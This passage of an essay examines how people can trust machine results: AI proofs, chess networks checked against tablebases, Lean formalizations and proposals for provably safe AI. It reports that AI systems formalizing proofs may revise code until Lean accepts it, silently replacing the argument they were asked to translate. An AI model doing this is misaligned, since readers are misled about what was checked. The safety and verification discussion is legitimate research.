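People have learned from other machine proofs. Leng turned ChatGPT's argument about Pythagorean triples into a proof that specialists can read. Hadari and Koberda report that after OpenAI's release in October, mathematicians held seminars on individual results, wrote their own accounts of them and looked for generalizations. These are successes that people chose to write about, so they don't show how many of the hundreds of results people will learn from if they put in the same effort.

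### True and persuasive explanations

Tao discussed the Jacobian problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm some of his calculations, so AI can already help people explain proofs. It is less clear whether it can explain them well by itself. Tao finds that AI systems write almost flawless sentences but often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ideas. He expects them to improve, but thinks a proof can also be too polished. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that readers can use to see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers and scribbling frustrated notes on them.

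AI proofs may be hard to understand partly because AI systems prove things differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which earlier results each proof cites. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. A reader may therefore find a machine's proof strange even if it is no harder than a familiar one.

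An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before checking the details. One good sign is an explanation of why the argument works that clearly separates the hard parts from the routine ones. This used to be useful evidence, because authors who could write one usually understood the subject. AI systems learn to produce text that looks like good mathematics, and Klowden and Tao warn that such text can look flawless and still contain a basic error, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Hadari and Koberda add that even a sophisticated explanation in a paper no longer shows that the person who posted it understands the result.

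A proof assistant can help with part of this problem. If the explanation is that a theorem follows from thirteen simpler statements, as in Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, people can state all thirteen in Lean and have it check both the statements and the step from them to the theorem. This catches false claims, but the statements may all be true and still explain nothing.

Readers can also test whether the explanation lets them do something new. If it identifies the condition that makes an argument work, they can remove that condition and see whether the argument fails where it should. In Tao's account, the linear and quadratic factors must not share a root, and a reader can check with a few small examples that problems arise exactly when they share one. A stricter test would follow Michie's standard for learning programs, that people should do better after hearing what the program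 has learned. Researchers could give one group of mathematicians the explanation and another only the proof, then ask both to solve a related problem. If the explanation had only persuaded the first group, they would do no better than the second.

None of this requires knowing how the machine found its proof. Tao could explain the counterexample without knowing what led Fable to it. Knowing that would still help people who want to make their own discoveries, but human authors often leave it out too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that Gowers values the moves that lead to a discovery and that finished proofs commonly omit them.

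Some machine proofs may have no explanation that people could follow. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, feared that such proofs would be hard to summarize because every low-level step might be necessary. They proposed the principle that every proof should have at least one version that fits within a given reader's limits and stays close enough to the original in meaning. But they had no standard way to measure that closeness, and they conceded that the principle might fail for some proofs.

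A complete rewrite shortened the Riemann code where simple cuts had failed, so a proof that seems impossible to shorten may only be badly written. Nobody has shortened the computer search behind the number 7,825 in a similar way.

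## Machine results that come with no proof to check

People can check a machine's proof without understanding it or trusting the machine that found it. Most results from AI systems can't be checked this way. A neural network calculates its outputs using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network does well on examples. A network may rate a chess position as winning or a medical scan as healthy, but it doesn't supply a certificate that someone else could check.

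### Neural networks measured against tablebases

Chess endings are good for measuring a network's reliability because tablebases give the correct results. Leela Chess Zero is a free program modeled on AlphaZero. Its network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these numbers to explore the moves ahead.

In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022), Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela's moves with a tablebase in nine endings with three or four pieces. They used every position in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. The table gives the number of mistakes in some of the four-piece endings.

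| Ending | Positions | Barely trained network | Trained network | Trained network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |
| All six four-piece endings | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 47,581 | 714 |

The barely trained network was wrong in about one position in ten. The trained network with a short search was wrong in about one in 29,000, and it made no mistakes with three pieces. A test on a thousand random four-piece positions would have had a 97 percent chance of finding no mistakes.

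In one position, two king moves win, but the program chose a third that only draws. On a scale where 1 is a certain win, the network rated the drawing move 0.91 and the better winning move 0.85. The search corrected this only after about 12,000 steps, 30 times as many as in the main test.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested the networks of two leading programs without search and added a sample of five-piece endings. Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32 percent of won positions and 1.07 percent of drawn ones, compared with 1.47 and 1.67 percent for Stockfish's.

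Some of Stockfish's mistakes would surprise a human player. In endgames with a queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87 percent of the won positions that its network misplayed, but in only 57.5 percent of those it played correctly. People rarely miss a chance to take the opponent's last pawn, so what they find easy is a poor predictor of where a network will fail.

These versions are now several years old, and both programs normally search before they move.

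### Checking evaluations against each other

For positions with more pieces, researchers usually have no table to compare a network with. Nobody can say in general how close the programs come to perfect play, because nobody knows what perfect play is (University of Alberta slides, 2024).

Researchers can still use part of the method for checking a tablebase, which is to compare each entry with the entries for the positions one move later. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations before and after a forced move, and in positions that are mirror images of each other. If two evaluations conflict, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

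*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network that gave the player to move a 12.3 percent chance of winning and an 82.3 percent chance of losing. The player could make a queen sacrifice that leads to mate, and after that move the same network gave the player a 100 percent chance of winning. Since the player is free to choose the sacrifice, the first evaluation was wrong. A tablebase with entries that conflicted like this would fail its consistency check.

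But a network can pass such tests and still be wrong, because its evaluations before and after a move may share the same error. A tablebase check avoids this because it covers every position and the recorded distances must count down to checkmate. Leela's evaluations are not distances, and outside small endings people can test only a tiny sample of them.

The problem with the network's numbers is the missing check. If a network gave a result and a distance for every position in an ending, and they all passed the full check, people could trust it as much as a tablebase.

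### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can be justified in relying on computer simulations that they can't check step by step. They use the idea of surveyability from mathematics to restate a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised about simulations. In their version, a simulation is opaque to people if they can't survey all the steps that would justify its result, which is the case for most simulations in science.

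Their solution, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, while a good cup that a bad machine made by luck does not.

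A good track record is one of four grounds that Durán and Formanek give for calling a simulation reliable. The second is testing whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations. The third is agreement between models built in different ways, such as two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that started from the same conditions. Comparing separately written tablebase programs is a similar check. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

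In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this view to machine learning and stresses that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", which it did with about 95 percent accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not simply memorized the pictures. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal, because facial features are not a sound basis for that conclusion.

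Durán's requirement makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply where people most need it. Experts can reject the face classifier because they know enough about crime and faces. If a network finds a pattern that nobody understands, they may be unable to tell whether the pattern is a sound basis for its answers, and the main reason to trust the network is then its record.

### New conditions

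Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past accuracy can't justify this trust by itself. Suppose a network gets 10,000 out of 10,000 randomly chosen cases right. If its true error rate were 3 in 10,000, it would have about a 5 percent chance of doing this, so the rate is probably lower. But this reasoning applies only to new cases from the same source as the test cases.

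Training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. In some fields, unusual events are also common enough to matter but so varied that no test can include them all. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but not by past accuracy alone, and not for the same reasons that they trust a thermometer or a colleague.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) shows how much a playing record can depend on the opponent. One of its networks, which works from hand-derived rules, plays king and rook against a bare king. It checkmated one computer defender from 61.79 percent of positions, but could force mate against every possible defense from only 8.66 percent. Judging it by its games against that defender would overstate its reliability about sevenfold.

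Even programs that play better than any human have predictable weaknesses. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela often misjudges positions that depend on zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage. In one game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced mate in five moves.

A network can keep working when conditions change. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a network trained to imitate chess games still followed the rules reliably in positions unlike any it had trained on, but only partly adapted its strategy to variants with a different starting position or different sets of pieces. A researcher who tested only whether its moves were legal would have missed this weakness in its strategy.

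The network itself can change, as well as the conditions. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that experts often recommend updating a system when its performance declines. But users may not understand how an update has changed the system's behavior, and the earlier record covers only the earlier version. Haque and colleagues' trained network made no mistakes with a queen against a bare king, while the later version that Sadmine and colleagues tested made 173 in about 18,000 won positions. Sadmine and colleagues had matched the network's strength to Stockfish's, so the update may not have caused the mistakes.

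Proof checkers with good track records can also fail. Lean's record was good until July 2026, when Kumar's false proof exploited a bug in its kernel. The developers could find and fix the faulty code because the kernel is supposed to follow written rules. Nobody has written rules for how a trained network should evaluate a chess position, so when a network makes a mistake, there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

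### Opaque networks and a priori knowledge

A trained network does not meet Duede and Davey's condition for gaining a priori knowledge from a computer, because people don't understand its reasoning. Duede and Davey imagine a network that sorts graphs by whether four colors are enough, and that has never made a mistake. If it reported that four colors were enough for every graph in a long list, mathematicians would have strong inductive grounds to believe it, but on this view they would not know it a priori.

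If the network instead picked out one graph that needed a fifth color, and people confirmed this by hand, they would know it a priori, regardless of how the network had found the graph.

Duede and Davey give a real example from 2023, when researchers had a language model write programs to search for large cap sets. In the case they studied, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A set of points is a cap set if no three different points in it add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The largest cap set known before had 496 points, and one of the programs found one with 512.

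Any two points determine the third point that would complete a forbidden trio. A person or a simple program can therefore check the new set by going through its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set. This proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

For longer results, Duede and Davey rely on a proof checker that people understand. They leave open whether anything similar could work in the sciences. Such a check would be difficult for a medical diagnosis, because no calculation based on the scan alone can settle whether the patient is ill.

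### A certificate for a different proof

A valid certificate can also mislead people about what a program has checked. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, for some smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force, the equations have no smooth solution that lasts forever with bounded energy. OpenAI released a written proof along with Lean code that it described as formalizing the paper's results.

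Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They first illustrate the problem with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factors the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)².

This equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean, but it returned a proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, and the theorem is true, but the argument ChatGPT was supposed to translate is still wrong.

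In a more technical example from OpenAI's paper, a lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function, which measure how sharply it varies, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less. The Lean proof adds up a different infinite series, which requires the extra derivative. In a second example, about the effect of pressure, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

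Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The weaker estimate was evidently enough for the Lean proof. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere would be relying on a statement that Lean had not checked.

They explain how such differences can arise. If the only goal is for Lean to accept a proof of the theorem, an AI system can keep revising its code until that happens, and it need not keep the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another.

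Having other AI systems compare the text with the code does not necessarily solve the problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI doing most of the checking for faithfulness. It reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, one of the people who examined the code, could not find a single statement there without a fatal error.

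Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in every case whether a piece of mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their proof uses definitions whose meaning depends on whether certain equations have solutions, which no program can always determine. This rules out a perfect general method, but it gives little indication of how often a good translator would fail on ordinary papers.

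Torres points out that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because it had no written version. That is no longer entirely true, since people have begun to publish explanations of it. Lean checked only the code, so its result doesn't extend to these explanations unless somebody checks that they match the code.

Publishing code first may make such mismatches more common. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean code as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable account.

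### Proofs that an AI system is safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should require powerful AI systems to come with machine-checked proofs that they meet stated safety requirements. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would have to trust only the checker and the requirements.

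In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues divided the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification. The certificate may give only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

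Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 meters per second and needs one second and 1 meter to stop. In the world model, people walk at no more than 2 meters per second. The specification requires the robot to stay at least 1 meter away from people while it is moving. If the robot brakes when someone comes within 4 meters, it travels at most 1 meter before stopping and the person walks at most 2 meters, so at least 1 meter remains between them. This proves that the robot meets the specification.

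The proof would not protect someone running toward the robot at 5 meters per second, because this breaks an assumption of the world model. The person would reach the robot in about 0.6 seconds, while it was still moving. The specification may also leave something out. For example, it covers only distance, so the robot could drop a box on someone without violating it.

Critics of these proposals raise both problems. "Safe" has no agreed formal statement, and even precise mathematical statements are hard to formalize. The Clay Institute published an official description of the Navier–Stokes problem in ordinary mathematical language, but *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a project to state the prize problems formally, had to fix a loophole in its version in April 2026 and another flaw in June. The June flaw returned in July, and the project removed it again. No comparable official text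 describes harm to people.

Logic can't show that a world model is accurate. Durán and Formanek's distinction between solving equations correctly and matching observations applies here. A proof can establish that the robot will behave safely in the model, but only experience can show how fast people run in a warehouse. Tymoczko argued that computers had brought experience into mathematics. The world model also brings experience into a proof of safety, even if the computer works perfectly.

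Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can allow for uncertainty by covering a range of possible behavior, so it doesn't have to predict everything. A specification can rule out serious harms without defining everything people value. People can also monitor whether the world behaves as the model assumes, and switch to a simpler, safer system when it doesn't.

This is a good reply for the robot. Its designers could allow for people running at 6 meters per second by making it brake at 8 meters instead of 4, although it would then stop more often and do less work. The reply is less convincing for an AI system that gives advice to millions of people, because the harm would depend on how they understood the advice and what they did with it. Nobody has a model of human behavior reliable enough for such a proof. A proof could still cover narrower properties, such as which files the system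 can change.

### What people can prove about software

Proofs about ordinary software avoid much of this difficulty, because programming languages can have exact rules. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests using formal proof to check that security policies are consistent, or that an automated contract limits someone's liability. The post argues that such problems are easier to solve than formalizing new mathematics, and that their financial benefit is easier to measure.

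In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. This kind of work used to be slow; experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the central part of an operating system.

The new proofs cover specific properties. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, can't crash because of a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is much stronger than running the programs on a million inputs and seeing no crash, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure.

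Yu and Jia point out that even verified software such as seL4 depends on firmware and hardware that nobody has fully checked. They also recall a lecture by Ken Thompson, who had computed the early chess tables. He showed that a compromised compiler can insert malicious behavior into a program whose source code is correct.

Anthropic and Theorem's results are strong evidence that an opaque network can produce work that people don't have to take on trust. But the proofs are about the libraries and do not show that Claude itself is safe. A similar proof about Claude would need a precise statement of what it should do in response to almost any text.

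### Microscope AI

Another proposal is to learn from a network without acting on its outputs. Evan Hubinger called this microscope AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) and credited the idea to Chris Olah. Researchers would train a network to predict a set of data, then examine its internals to find out what it had learned. People would use this knowledge to make their own decisions. Because the network would never make decisions in the world, nobody would have to trust it under new conditions.

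The tablebase experiments show that having access to information is not enough to understand it. Roycroft could look up the best moves in any position with two bishops against a knight, but after about a year he had only partly mastered the ending. Anyone who has the file of a network's weights can likewise read every number in it, but as Duede notes, people generally can't tell from the numbers how the parts work together to produce an answer.

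Progress in the chess experiments often depended on finding a better description, such as the eight concepts an expert supplied for Shapiro's rules. Researchers who examine a network will probably need similar help to turn its weights into concepts people can use.

Networks may still be easier to learn from than tablebases. A tablebase stores a separate answer for each position, so it needs no general ideas. A network that plays well in positions it wasn't trained on must use some general patterns, which people may be able to learn. The four grandmasters who studied concepts from AlphaZero improved, but they already knew far more about chess than most people know about a new scientific problem.

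What people learn from a network could also be wrong. Leela made mistakes even in some four-piece endings, and players who copied its ideas might copy its errors. In small endings, researchers could test an extracted method against a tablebase in every position. Scientists would usually have to run experiments to test what they learned from a network.

The networks in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* show why such a test is useful. The hand-derived rules for the king-and-rook ending often failed against the best defense. A second version, with tablebase results built in, forced mate from all 175,168 positions in at most 16 moves. The paper found no compact alternative that always worked, but this is weak evidence that no simple method exists, because Torres-Quevedo's machine played this ending by rules in about 1915.

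Even if it worked well, microscope AI would suit only some tasks. Scientists could spend years studying a network that predicts how proteins fold, but a network that steers a car has to act within a fraction of a second. Companies would also have to give up the income from selling a network's outputs, unless they sold some networks and used others only for study.
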